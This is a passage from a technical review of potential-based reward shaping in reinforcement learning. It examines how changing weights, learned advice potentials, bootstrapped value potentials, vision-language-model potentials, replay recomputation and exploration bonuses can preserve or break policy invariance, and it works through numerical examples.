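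Suppose the goal is 50 steps away. Each of the first 49 steps gives a reward of −1 and the last gives 100, so with γ = 0.99 the route has a discounted return of about 22. Lava is one step away, and stepping into it ends the episode with a reward of 0. Now add shaping with a potential of −100 in every non-terminal state and a weight that starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 per step. This lowers the return of the route to the goal by about 38.5 relative to the lava, so the agent gets a higher return by stepping into the lava.

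### Schedules without a residual term

The simplest precaution is to change the weight only between episodes. Each episode then has a single weight w, so the sum telescopes to −wΦ(s₀) plus a boundary term, which a terminal potential of zero removes. The agent solves a series of differently shaped tasks that all have the same optimal policies. The designer doesn't need to know how large the potentials are or how much a delay reduces the return.

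When a program runs many copies of the environment at once, the copies usually finish their episodes at different times. If they all share one weight and the program lowers it after every update, the weight changes in the middle of most episodes. To avoid this, each copy has to keep the same weight from the start of an episode to its end.

Changes at long intervals come close to this. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) describes a system for several agents that forage together, in which language models propose new settings for a potential-based shaping term. At checkpoints in training, the system tests each proposal against a branch with no change before adopting it. If a change takes effect between episodes, no residual term arises. The paper does not claim policy invariance, because its potentials may use variables that exist only during training.

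Designers can use the paired form, as Bahrpeyma recommends, when a task has no episode boundaries or when they want the weight to fall within an episode. The product w_kΦ is a time-indexed potential, so Devlin and Kudenko's proof applies to it without change.

The same form works for a weight that responds to the agent's progress if the terminal potential is zero, because the guarantee in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) also covers potentials that depend on that progress. Without pairing, the agent could influence when such a weight falls as well as which state it is in at the time.

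Neither precaution fixes the problem of outdated estimates. As the weight falls from 1 to 0, the correct shaped value of every action in a state rises by Φ(s). If potentials are positive, the stored values are too low, which is the harmful direction in the earlier example of two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8. A designer therefore has reason to finish the fade while the agent is still exploring.

A slow schedule makes the residual term negligible even without pairing. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026), agents learn the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with extra rewards for actions such as picking up ingredients. The weight of these rewards falls linearly to zero over 60 million environment steps, or by about 0.000000017 a step. The paper does not describe the rewards as potential-based, so the residual formula does not apply to them,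 but the schedule gives an idea of the speeds used in practice. If the weight fell at this rate in the finish-or-wait example, the agent would gain 0.00000015 points by waiting and lose 0.1. If 1,000 copies of the game shared the step count, so that the weight fell 1,000 times as fast within each episode, the bonus would still be far too small to matter.

### Learners that can exploit a falling weight

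The table of returns shows which policy is best for an agent that knows the schedule. Whether a real agent learns to wait depends on how it estimates returns.

Suppose a Q-learning agent's table has one entry for waiting and one for finishing, with no record of the time. While the weight is 1, the entries settle at −9.1 and −9. The agent computes the value of waiting from the immediate reward of −1 and its current estimate for finishing, −9, so it doesn't account for the coming fall in the weight. Once the weight is 0.8, the entries move to −7.1 and −7. If the entries adjust as quickly as the weight falls, the agent prefers to finish at every stage, although waiting would have given a higher shaped return.

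The result changes if the agent has the step number as an input. It then stores a separate value for finishing at the next step, when the weight will be 0.8, and that value is −7. Waiting is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−7) = −7.3, so the agent learns to wait. The guarantee for the paired form relies on including the time in the state, but with the obvious form, including it makes the residual term easier for the agent to exploit.

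An agent may also be able to infer the time without a clock. In Yang's task, for example, it can tell the step within the episode from the number of capacitors already on the chip. An agent with a memory could estimate the current weight from recent rewards.

Some methods respond to the falling weight even when they are not given the time, because they learn from rewards actually received over several steps. REINFORCE, which Yang uses for capacitor placement, raises the probability of actions that were followed by high returns. In an episode where the weight drops from 1 to 0.8 during a wait, the return it measures is −7.3. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* explains that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used relative of REINFORCE, combines rewards over a short horizon with an estimate of what follows. PPO can therefore respond to the part of the fall within that horizon.

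The agent also needs enough repetitions to learn to exploit the falling weight. If the weight goes from 1 to 0 in every episode, the agent meets the same opportunity thousands of times. If the schedule runs once over the whole of training, a sudden drop in mid-episode happens only once. The agent then gets a single extra reward for whatever it was doing in a high-potential state, which has little effect if the learning rate is small. But if thousands of parallel copies of the agent get the extra reward in the same batch, one update may contain a consistent push towards those states.

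A replay buffer can preserve or remove the effect, depending on what it stores. If the program stores each shaping reward as the agent received it, the data contain a mixture of old weights. The program can instead store the task reward and the two potentials separately, and apply the current weight to both potentials whenever it uses a transition. Bahrpeyma points out that this recomputation is ordinary fixed shaping at that moment, so no residual term remains in the update. The agent still has a moving target, because the next change in the weight will alter all the recomputed rewards.

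Reward normalisation can introduce an unintended changing weight. Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread to keep them in a convenient range. If that estimate changes during an episode, the agent receives a state's potential at one scale and loses it at another. A falling estimate has the same effect on the potentials as a rising weight, but it also enlarges the task rewards. The change from step to step is usually small once the estimate is based on plenty of data, but it can be large early in training.

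### What experiments have compared

No published experiment seems to have measured the residual term by running the same falling schedule with and without pairing. Bahrpeyma reports that none of the scheduled methods selected for his survey used the paired form. He warns that the selection is not exhaustive, and its methods scale auxiliary rewards that were not designed to preserve the optimal policy.

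Yang's experiments compare shaping with no shaping. On a 25-by-25 grid, shaping improved the score of Yang's own network from −15.70 to −17.40, where lower is better, and that of a network from earlier work from −10.53 to −13.34. Each setting was run with only one random seed. Scores can therefore improve greatly under the schedule, but Yang reports no capacitor run with a constant weight or with the paired form, so the effect of the potential cannot be separated from that of the fade. In another task, placing larger circuit blocks, Yang found that a cosine schedule had no advantage over a small constant weight. The weighted term in that task directly shifted the program's preferences among actions, so the comparison does not measure the residual term in a reward.

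The residual term is probably absent from these experiments. Yang's schedule advances with the training step, and each step uses a batch of completed layouts, so the weight should be constant within an episode. Invariance fails because of the boundary term. Yang's proof covers only episodes that end in the same state, but different layouts are different final states with different potentials. With γ = 1 and an empty chip at the start, shaping adds β times the potential of the finished layout to its score. For any β above zero, the program may therefore choose a layout that scores well on the designer's formula over one that performs better in the simulator.

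In this case, lowering the weight between episodes makes the shaping safer, because the unwanted preference shrinks with β and disappears when β reaches zero. But the program Yang tested on new chips may come from earlier in training, because Yang checked progress every five epochs and kept the version with the best validation score.

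## A potential learned from advice, and the error in its proof

A potential rates states, but people often find it easier to give advice about actions. A driving instructor, for example, tells a learner when to brake and where to turn. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) proposed dynamic potential-based advice, which converts such advice into a time-indexed potential. This was supposed to let the designer reward any behaviour without changing the optimal policy. However, their proof contains an error, and the method can change which policy is optimal.

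### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan had already extended shaping in 2003 to potentials that depend on the action as well as the state. If a′ is the action the agent takes in the next state, the shaping reward is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a).

The sum telescopes as before, but the part left over now contains the first action:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a).

Because this offset depends on the action, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares shaped values.

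Harutyunyan and colleagues thought such potentials were hard to write. Suppose an expert wants the agent to take action a in state s, and gives that pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. Without discounting, the agent receives 0 − 1 = −1 for following the advice. To make the reward positive, the expert would have to raise the potentials of whatever comes next, which requires knowing where each action leads. (The penalty does less harm than it seems to, because an agent that adds the potential back starts out preferring a by 1 point.)

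### Learning the potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert name the extra reward directly. Call it R†(s, a); it might be 1 point for every step to the right. The program then learns Φ as a second table of action values, for the negative of this reward. After each transition it makes the update

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)],

where β is the learning rate of the potential. This is the update rule of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. The agent learns its ordinary action values at the same time, from the task reward plus the shaping reward

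F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′, a′) − Φ_t(s, a).

This is Devlin and Kudenko's paired form with actions added. The minus sign in front of R† makes the shaping reward come out as the advice. Once Φ has converged for a given policy, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γ × (expected value of Φ(s′, a′)),

and moving the terms around gives

γ × (expected value of Φ(s′, a′)) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a).

On average, the agent receives exactly the reward the expert asked for. A single transition may bring more or less, depending on whether the next state and action have a higher or lower potential than expected. For the potential to keep up with a changing policy, Harutyunyan and colleagues require the agent's learning rate, α, to become vanishingly small compared with β.

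### Two meanings of time zero

Their invariance proof sums the discounted shaping rewards from time 0, and every term cancels except −Φ₀(s, a). They conclude that an agent can recover the optimal policy by adding Φ₀(s, a) to its shaped values. If the potential starts at zero, there is nothing to add, and the agent can choose the action with the highest shaped value.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, the 2020 paper by Behboudian and colleagues, locates the mistake in the subscript. An action value counts rewards from the moment the agent takes the action, whenever in training that happens. The 2015 proof labels this moment 0 and then treats Φ₀ as the potential at the start of training. The two coincide only for the first action the agent ever takes. If the agent takes action a in state s at step t, the same cancellation gives

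Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ_t(s, a).

A program can start the potential at zero, but it can't keep it there, because the method works by changing it.

Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem is unaffected, because their potential depends only on the state and the time. With an action-dependent potential, the total shaping reward depends on which action the agent chooses, so the agent can choose the action with the larger total.

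Harutyunyan, first author of the paper that made the original claim, is also an author of the 2020 paper that refutes it. In a master's thesis, Behboudian also thanks her for her help. As of October 2026, the publisher's page for the original paper still shows the abstract with the guarantee and has no correction notice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, from 2025, accepts that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

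### What the agent ends up maximising

The converged potential is the negative of the advice reward the agent can expect from now on. Subtracting it therefore adds that expected advice to the value of each action:

Q_shaped(s, a) = Q(s, a) + (expected discounted total of R† after taking a in s).

These are the values the agent would have if the designer had added R† directly to the task reward. The method is supposed to let the designer use an arbitrary reward without changing the optimal policy, but once it converges, it gives the agent that same reward.

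The 2015 paper's two main results are therefore incompatible. Action values depend only on the average reward for each action, so a shaping reward that equals R† on average has the same effect on them as R†. If R† is the bonus that led the bicycle to ride in circles, the shaping reward can't both equal it on average and leave the optimal policy unchanged.

The preference reverses in the following example. A state has two actions, each of which ends the episode. The better action has a task reward of 1.0 and the worse one 0.8, but the expert mistakenly offers 1 point for the worse one. The potential starts at zero, its learning rate is 0.5, and the terminal potential is zero.

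| Times the agent has tried the worse action | Its potential | Shaping reward on the next try | Its shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 |
| Many | −1 | 1 | 1.8 |

The better action keeps its value of 1.0 throughout. After a single try, the worse action has the higher shaped value. An agent that added the current potential back would get 0.8 in every row and choose correctly, if its estimates of the shaped values were accurate.

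### Tests with good advice

The experiments in the 2015 paper seemed to support the claim. The agent started in the top left corner of a 20-by-20 grid, and the only task reward was for reaching a goal in the bottom right. The advice gave 1 point for every move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues ran 50 repetitions of 100 episodes each, with γ = 0.99. An agent that received the advice as a plain extra reward did worse as training went on, because it found a cycle of moves that kept earning points. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal much sooner than an agent without advice.

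The second task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 10,000 steps. The advice was a small reward for pushing the cart to the side the pole was leaning towards. When each agent used its best discount factor, the agent with the learned potential balanced the pole for an average of 9,982 steps in the last tenth of training, compared with 9,511 for the plain extra reward and 5,115 for no advice. When all three used a discount factor of 0.8, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115.

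Behboudian and colleagues repeated the comparison with no advice on both tasks, using a slightly different cart and pole, and also found that the learned potential sped up learning. They think the fault went unnoticed because the 2015 paper never tested misleading advice. That explanation is convincing for the pole task. An agent that collects the advice reward forever has to keep the pole up forever, so the plain reward, or a method that turns into it, does little harm.

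It doesn't fully explain the grid, where the plain reward did trap the agent. If the goal is worth 1 point, walking straight to it earns a discounted total of about 32 points, nearly all of them from the advice. Stepping right and then left forever earns about 50. An agent with a fully converged potential has the same incentive, but the agents in the experiment went to the goal.

The most likely reason is that the potential had not converged. The plain reward gives a full point from the first step, while the shaping reward starts at zero and grows only as the program learns the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the shaping reward equals the advice only after convergence. If so, their experiment measured a temporary stage in which the advice was still weak, and a longer run in the same grid could have ended in the same cycle. Neither paper tests this explanation.

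### Bad advice in a grid of four squares

To test the claim, Behboudian and colleagues built a two-by-two grid in which the expert gave 1 point for each move away from the goal. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, which ended the episode, and 0 for every other move. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps. The agents learned by Sarsa with γ = 0.3, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

The agent did not converge to the optimal policy with the learned potential. Behboudian and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of the two tables and used the best combination for each method, so poorly chosen learning rates are an unlikely cause. They also checked whether the agent had stopped exploring too early. In the main experiment, the probability of a random action fell from 0.1 to 0, and starting it at 0.3 or 0.5 did not help.

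More exploration could not have helped much, because the shaped task had the wrong optimal policy. An agent next to the goal gets 1 point for entering it, but if it instead steps away for a point of advice, steps back and repeats this forever, its discounted total is 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. Further exploration could, however, correct the outdated estimates described earlier.

The corrected agent, which added the current potential Φ_t(s, a) back before choosing, did find the optimal policy in spite of the bad advice.

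### Why the correction slows learning

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice, so that the expert rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the optimal policy, but it took longer than an agent with no advice. They also report no speed-up from the corrected version in the larger grid or the pole-balancing task.

They explain this by a delay between the two tables. Good advice is a positive reward, so the potential of an advised action falls below zero and keeps falling while the program learns it. The agent's stored value for that action reflects the less negative potentials of earlier updates. Adding the latest potential therefore subtracts more than shaping has added so far, which makes the advised action look worse than it is.

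Consider an advised action that ends the episode without any task reward, as most attempts do before the agent has found the goal. With good advice, the corrected agent used learning rates of 0.2 for its own values and 0.1 for the potential. If both tables start at zero, the stored value is still 0 after the first try and the potential is −0.1, so the corrected value is −0.1. The corrected value falls to about −0.27 after six tries and is still −0.11 after twenty. An action that nobody recommended and that has brought no reward stays at 0, so the advice itself makes the agent avoid the recommended action. With bad advice, the temporary penalty falls on the bad moves, where it may be useful.

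Learning the potential faster, or starting with a finished one, would not remove the problem. Because Φ is the negative of the expected advice, an agent that starts with an empty value table and adds a finished Φ back initially lowers the value of every recommended action by the full amount of that advice. If Φ had the opposite sign, the agent would initially prefer those actions, like the agent in the expert's example with a single potential of 1. But the shaping reward would then equal the negative of the advice, which the 2015 method was designed to avoid.

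Once both tables are accurate, the correction removes the advice and leaves the ordinary task values. The advice can then help only by influencing early choices, and in this method it steers the agent against the advice. Behboudian and colleagues' replacement, policy-invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. It uses the advice only to bias the agent's choices, with a weight that falls to zero.

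The correction also requires the program to keep the potential table for as long as the agent uses the shaped values. It works only for agents that choose actions by comparing their values. An agent that learns its action probabilities directly, as in REINFORCE, has no action values to correct.

### When an action-dependent offset is harmless

An offset that differs between actions does not always change the best choice. In the example with task rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, advice worth less than 0.2 for the worse action would not change their order. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* generalizes this into two conditions. After shaping, all policies that are optimal for the task must have equal value, and every non-optimal action must still have a strictly lower value than the optimal ones.

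The first part matters when several actions are equally good. If two actions both have a value of 1.0 and the advice adds 0.1 to one, only that one remains optimal. The agent loses no task reward, but the set of optimal policies has changed, so optimal-policy invariance in the strict sense fails.

The 2025 paper proves that some shaping terms meet this condition but cannot be reproduced by any potential-based term whose expected total does not depend on the action. Its method changes a shaping reward only where the reward would make a suboptimal action look optimal or an optimal one look suboptimal. In the ideal version, the program compares the true values of the actions under the task reward and under the shaping reward, and makes the smallest change that restores the order. An agent in training has only estimates of these values, and they are least reliable early on, when it most needs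 advice. The program may then correct harmless advice or let harmful advice through.

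## Potentials recomputed from the learner's own experience

The ideal potential, the optimal value of each state, is unknown before training. But an agent that learns action values always has an estimate of it, and the estimate usually improves with training. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses that estimate as the potential. This potential depends only on the state, so it avoids the error in the advice potentials, whose offset differed between actions. However, the agent now computes the shaping reward from the same estimates that the reward trains.

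### The agent's own values as a potential

Let V(s) be the agent's highest action value in state s. The potential is Φ(s) = ηV(s), where η is a number that the designer chooses. With this shaping added to the task reward r, Q-learning moves an estimate towards

r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′).

This requires changing one line in an existing program. Each update computes both potentials from the current estimates, even if the agent made the transition long ago. Adamczyk and colleagues distinguish this from Devlin and Kudenko's potential, which changes with every step in the environment. They prove convergence separately instead of relying on the 2012 theorem.

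Their proof covers a table of values that the program recomputes in full sweeps, using the exact transition probabilities. If η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), each sweep brings any two tables closer together, so repeated sweeps converge to a single table. Writing V₀ and Q₀ for the optimal values without shaping, the final values are

V(s) = V₀(s)/(1 + η) and Q(s, a) = Q₀(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)]V₀(s).

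The amount subtracted is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best.

For γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005. The final potential is then at most half a per cent of the true value, so the theorem covers only very weak shaping. Adamczyk and colleagues used η from 0.5 to 10 in their Atari experiments.

Larger values of η can still work when the agent updates its estimate gradually. For example, suppose a state's only action ends the episode with a reward of 1, and η is 2. A full sweep replaces V with 1 − 2V, so the estimate goes from 0 to 1, −1, 3 and −5, and diverges. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves only a tenth of the way each time, so its estimate goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.219, and settles at the correct shaped value of 1/3. Values above the limit can also work with full sweeps. In a seven-by-seven grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit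 is 0.11, Adamczyk and colleagues got the best results with η at about three times that value. The table then converged in roughly 20 per cent fewer sweeps than without shaping.

They also prove a result that makes the method look less like guidance. When an agent learns only state values, one step at a time, bootstrapped shaping has exactly the same effect as dividing all rewards by 1 + η and multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η. The reason is that the correction can be rewritten as

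r − ηV(s) + γ(1 + η)V(s′) − V(s) = (1 + η)[r/(1 + η) + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Action values have one further term, η[Q(s, a) − V(s)]. When η is positive, this term is zero for the best action and negative for all others, so it makes the differences between actions larger relative to the values themselves. Adamczyk and colleagues call this regularisation, although the word usually means keeping a quantity small. With η = 2, two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8 end up at 0.33 and 0.13. The gap is still 0.2, but the state's value has shrunk to a third of what it was. A neural network may find such a gap easier to learn, but the paper does not test this.

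### Forty Atari games

For the Atari games, Adamczyk and colleagues added the shaping to a deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. They trained it on 40 games for 10 million steps each, with six values of η and an unshaped control, and repeated every run five times. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level, on a scale where random play counts as zero. The best single value of η across all games was about 2.

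They also chose the best of the six values of η separately for each game. Shaping then improved the score by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, more than doubled it in five and lowered it in six. This count overstates the benefit, because the best of six noisy averages will often beat a single control by luck. If η made no difference, the unshaped agent would still score highest in about one game in seven, or 5.7 of the 40, which is close to the six observed. The aggregate scores are better evidence, since several fixed values of η gave a lasting improvement in them.

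Those scores don't show why the method helps. All runs had the same nominal learning rate, and the paper reports no unshaped run with a higher one. Some of the gain may therefore come from larger updates and not from the information in the potential.

In continuous control tasks, shaping helped on a simple pendulum over a wide range of η. The gain on a hopping robot was small enough to be due to chance, and there was no significant gain on a simulated humanoid.

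### A potential learned from pictures

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, a 2026 preprint by Müller and Kudenko, combines the agent's experience with outside knowledge. The agent supplies camera images of the states it has visited, and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, compares them. The method has five steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps while the program saves the images.
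2. Every 4,000 steps, the program draws 20 random pairs of images. For each pair, it asks the vision-language model which image is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer", or whether there is no difference.
3. It trains a smaller network to give each image a score, r. The network's predicted probability that image i beats image j is exp(rᵢ)/[exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)], and training makes these predictions fit the answers.
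4. It converts the scores to potentials between 0 and 0.9 and sets the potential of terminal states to zero. The maximum is below the goal reward of 1, so that the step to the goal still brings a positive reward.
5. It recomputes the shaping rewards in the replay buffer with the new potential, and the agent goes on learning.

A run of a million steps includes about 250 revisions of the potential and 5,000 comparisons. The buffer holds 200,000 transitions, so without the fifth step it would contain rewards computed with about 50 versions of the potential.

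Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, four from the Meta-World benchmark and three from Franka Kitchen. In each task, the agent earned 1 point for every step the object was in its goal position. They used two small vision-language models, with 16 and 8 billion parameters, that fit on a single graphics card. They argue for small models on the grounds that, because of policy invariance, a wrong potential should only slow learning.

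The researchers checked the models' answers for every pair among 100 images per task against the actual distances between gripper, object and goal. Always choosing the image in the same position in each pair would be right 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Task | Correct preferences | Learning with the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster than with the task reward alone, and than with a human-designed reward |
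| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster than with the task reward alone |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than with the task reward alone |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly better than with the task reward alone |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster than with the task reward alone |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster than with the task reward alone |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster than with the task reward alone |

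The model used for the first four tasks chose the second image in at least 80 per cent of pairs, whichever order the images came in. Yet the agents learned to press the button and open the window faster and more reliably than they learned the kitchen tasks, where the preferences were more accurate but the robot was harder to control.

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, uses the learned score directly as the reward in tasks that have no other reward. To compare it fairly with their own method, Müller and Kudenko added the task reward to the score. This combination matched their method on the window and microwave tasks but interfered with learning on the button, burner and light-switch tasks. One would expect this difference if errors in the score can change the optimal policy when it is used as a direct reward but not when it is used as a potential.

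The most severe test replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave the wrong answer every time. On the door task, agents shaped this way learned more slowly at first, but they still learned to open the door and ended up ahead of agents without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping may have improved exploration. Buffer size could also explain the result, because the shaped agents learned from their latest 200,000 transitions while the unshaped agents kept a million. The test is also weak evidence about changing potentials, because answers that are always wrong give the network a consistent, reversed ranking to learn.

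### Two ways to recompute a stored reward

The preprint cites the 2012 theorem to justify changing the potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma objects that the theorem doesn't cover recomputed rewards, and adds that the consequences depend on what the program recomputes.

If the program updates the potential of the state the agent enters but keeps the old potential for the state it leaves, the shaping terms no longer telescope. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states forever, with γ = 0.9. Both states had a potential of 0 when the agent made the stored transitions and now have a potential of 5. Each transition then has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so moving back and forth forever gives a total discounted shaping reward of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45.

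If the program updates both potentials, each transition has a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Over an endless loop, these rewards have a discounted sum of −5, which is −Φ of the starting state.

If we add an exit that ends the episode with a task reward of 10, leaving is better than staying by 10 points without shaping. With both potentials updated, leaving is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and staying is worth −5, so the margin is still 10. With only the arrival potential updated, leaving is worth 10 and staying is worth 45, so the agent should circle forever, like Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist. This is worse than the effect of a falling weight, which limits the total bonus. Here the agent can collect the false reward for as long as the old departure potentials remain in the buffer.

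In the robot experiments, potentials stay below 0.9 and γ is 0.99. With these settings, the false reward could reach 0.89 per step, nearly as much as the agent earns for having the object in its goal position.

Müller and Kudenko's text suggests that they use the harmless version, which refreshes both potentials. They define the shaping reward with a single potential at both ends, and their pseudocode recomputes the shaping rewards with the updated model and doesn't mention keeping old departure values. The program also has the images needed to do this, because it saves one for each state the agent reaches. But they never state that they refresh both potentials, and they don't link to code that would settle the matter. Their good results are weak evidence that they do. The faulty version might make an agent hover in a highly rated state, but the fault would be hard to see if the goal had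 the highest ratings.

Bahrpeyma argues that the paper cites the wrong theorem even for the harmless version. The 2012 theorem describes one process in which each potential applies at its own time. A complete refresh instead gives the learner a sequence of tasks, each with a fixed potential, as recomputing stored rewards with a new weight does. The 1999 theorem applies to each of these tasks, but neither theorem shows that a learner will keep up with the sequence.

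This only slightly weakens the preprint's main claim. If every task in the sequence has the same optimal policies as the original, no version of the potential makes a worse policy optimal, which is what Müller and Kudenko wanted to show. They concede in their conclusion that frequent changes in the shaped rewards "may hinder convergence", and they propose designing agents that account for such changes.

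Another recent algorithm does contain a mismatch in its pseudocode. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026), a language model divides a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one, and this score is the potential. On each step, the algorithm uses the old subgoal for both potentials and only then checks whether to move on to the next. Suppose the agent completes a subgoal, which gives a score of 1, and the same state scores 0.2 for the next subgoal. The shaping reward adds γ × 1 when the agent arrives in that state but subtracts only 0.2 when it leaves. With γ = 0.9, the net gain is 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72, discounted to the step on which the agent arrived.

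This leftover term is missing from the invariance proof because the sum is written as if each arrival potential already used the next subgoal. The term also could not appear in the numerical check on three states, since the potentials there did not depend on subgoals. Choosing the next subgoal first and using it in the arrival potential removes the term.

### Learning from a sequence of tasks

A complete refresh changes the target value for every stored transition. If a state's potential rises from 0 to 5, the correct shaped value of each of its actions falls by 5, and the network has to learn the new values before the next revision. These targets change every 4,000 steps in the robot experiments and with every network update in bootstrapped shaping.

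Refreshing the buffer also lets the agent correct an outdated estimate without trying the action again, which an agent with a plain table can't do. In the earlier example of two actions worth 1.0 and 0.8, the potential fell from 5 to 0, and the agent never corrected its estimate of −4 for the better action because it had stopped trying it. With a refreshed buffer, an old transition with that action now has a total reward of 1.0 instead of −4, and the estimate rises each time the program replays that transition. This works as long as the buffer still contains such a transition. If the program left the old reward in place, replay would keep teaching the agent that the better action is worth −4.

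With bootstrapped shaping, errors can also feed back into the potential. If the agent overestimates a state by 1 point and η is 2, the target for an action leading to that state is too high by 3γ points, compared with γ points without shaping. The same error lowers the targets for actions in the overestimated state by 2 points, which helps correct it. When values are stored in a table and η is small, the convergence proof shows that the corrections outweigh the amplified errors. Bahrpeyma points out that such proofs don't establish what happens with neural networks, replay and delayed copies of the network.

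### Target networks

DQN estimates the value of the next state with a delayed copy of its network, called the target network. In the Atari experiments, it replaced this copy every 1,000 steps. The delay is meant to keep the learning target steady, but the delay also creates a mismatch when the potential changes, even if the shaping reward itself is consistent.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the next state's potential has risen from 0 to 5 since the target network was last updated. The new shaping reward includes 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points for arriving there. The state's correct shaped value is now 5 points lower, which would cancel the 4.5 after discounting, but the target network still gives the old value. The action leading to the state is therefore overvalued by 4.5 points relative to an action leading to a state whose potential has not changed.

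The ordinary Q-learning table has a similar lag, but it can start correcting the next state's value at the agent's next visit. With a target network, the correction has no effect until the program makes a new copy. The error doesn't grow between copies, because the network keeps moving towards the same wrong target. If the potential then stays fixed, the error disappears once the network has learned the lower value and the program has copied it. If the potential keeps rising, part of the error comes back after each copy, and the agent keeps an incentive to visit states whose potential is rising.

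The robot experiments use soft actor-critic, which updates its target network gradually. Every second update moves the target network 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current network in Meta-World and 0.1 per cent in Franka Kitchen. Assuming one update per step, when the next revision comes after 4,000 steps, the old parameters have almost no weight left in Meta-World but still have a weight of about 13 per cent in Franka Kitchen.

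An obvious precaution is to compute the potential from the target network too, so that it changes less often. Bahrpeyma suggests this for potentials based on value estimates, but notes that it is not an established solution. Adamczyk and colleagues had already tried it and found, contrary to their expectations, that shaping improved the Atari scores only when they computed the potential from the current network.

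The paper doesn't explain the result, but the example of the state worth 1 suggests a possible reason. When the potential comes from a frozen copy, the departure term −2V(s) stays fixed while the estimate rises, so the network can overshoot, as the full sweeps did. If the current network supplies the potential instead, the term becomes more negative as the estimate rises, which stops the estimate at 1/3. The amount of overshoot in practice depends on how far the network moves between copies, which the paper does not report.

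### Multi-step returns

Many agents add up the rewards of several steps before adding an estimate of later rewards. For three steps, the target is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃). If the program computes all three shaping rewards with the same potential, their discounted sum is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). In the two-state loop, where the potential is now 5, this sum is 0.729 × 5 − 5 = −1.355.

If the program refreshes only the arrival potentials, the same three steps add 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 = 12.195 points of shaping reward. A longer return includes more of the false reward directly, before the agent has learned anything wrong about the later states.

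Stored rewards that the program never refreshes also fail to cancel if the potential changed between steps and the program did not use the paired form.

The value estimate at the end of a multi-step return can still be out of date. If the target network does not yet reflect a rise in the last state's potential from 0 to 5, the error is 0.9³ × 5 = 3.645 points in a three-step target, compared with 4.5 in a one-step target. Longer returns therefore reduce the error from an outdated target network, but the program must keep more shaping rewards consistent.

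## Exploration bonuses that shrink with experience

Before an agent has found any reward, its value estimates contain no information about where to go, so a potential computed from them is of little use. In such cases, designers often add an exploration bonus, an extra reward for states or events that are new to the agent. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience, so the shaping term changes during training even without a set schedule. Most exploration bonuses are not differences of a potential, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover them, and an agent may keep exploring when it should be doing its task.

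### Counts and prediction errors

The simplest bonus is α/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s and α sets the size of the bonus. The first visit earns α and the hundredth earns α/100. Counting visits works only if the agent returns to exactly the same states, which rarely happens when the states are camera images. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes a substitute called the pseudo-count. A program learns which states resemble each other and estimates how often the agent has visited states similar to s.

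Other bonuses equal the error of a neural network that learns to predict something about the agent's observations. The error is large in unfamiliar places and falls as the network trains on them. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the network predicts the consequences of the agent's actions. In random network distillation (RND), which needs less computation, it predicts the output of a second network that has fixed random weights and receives the same observation.

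In both cases, the reward for the same transition depends on what the agent has done before. An agent that stays in one room uses up the bonus there, while the bonus in the other rooms stays high.

As bonuses shrink, stored values become too high because they still include the larger bonuses from earlier visits. A greedy agent therefore returns to the state, receives less reward than estimated and lowers the estimate. A falling positive potential, by contrast, left stored values too low, so the agent could avoid a good action forever.

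### When the shrinking restores the original optimum

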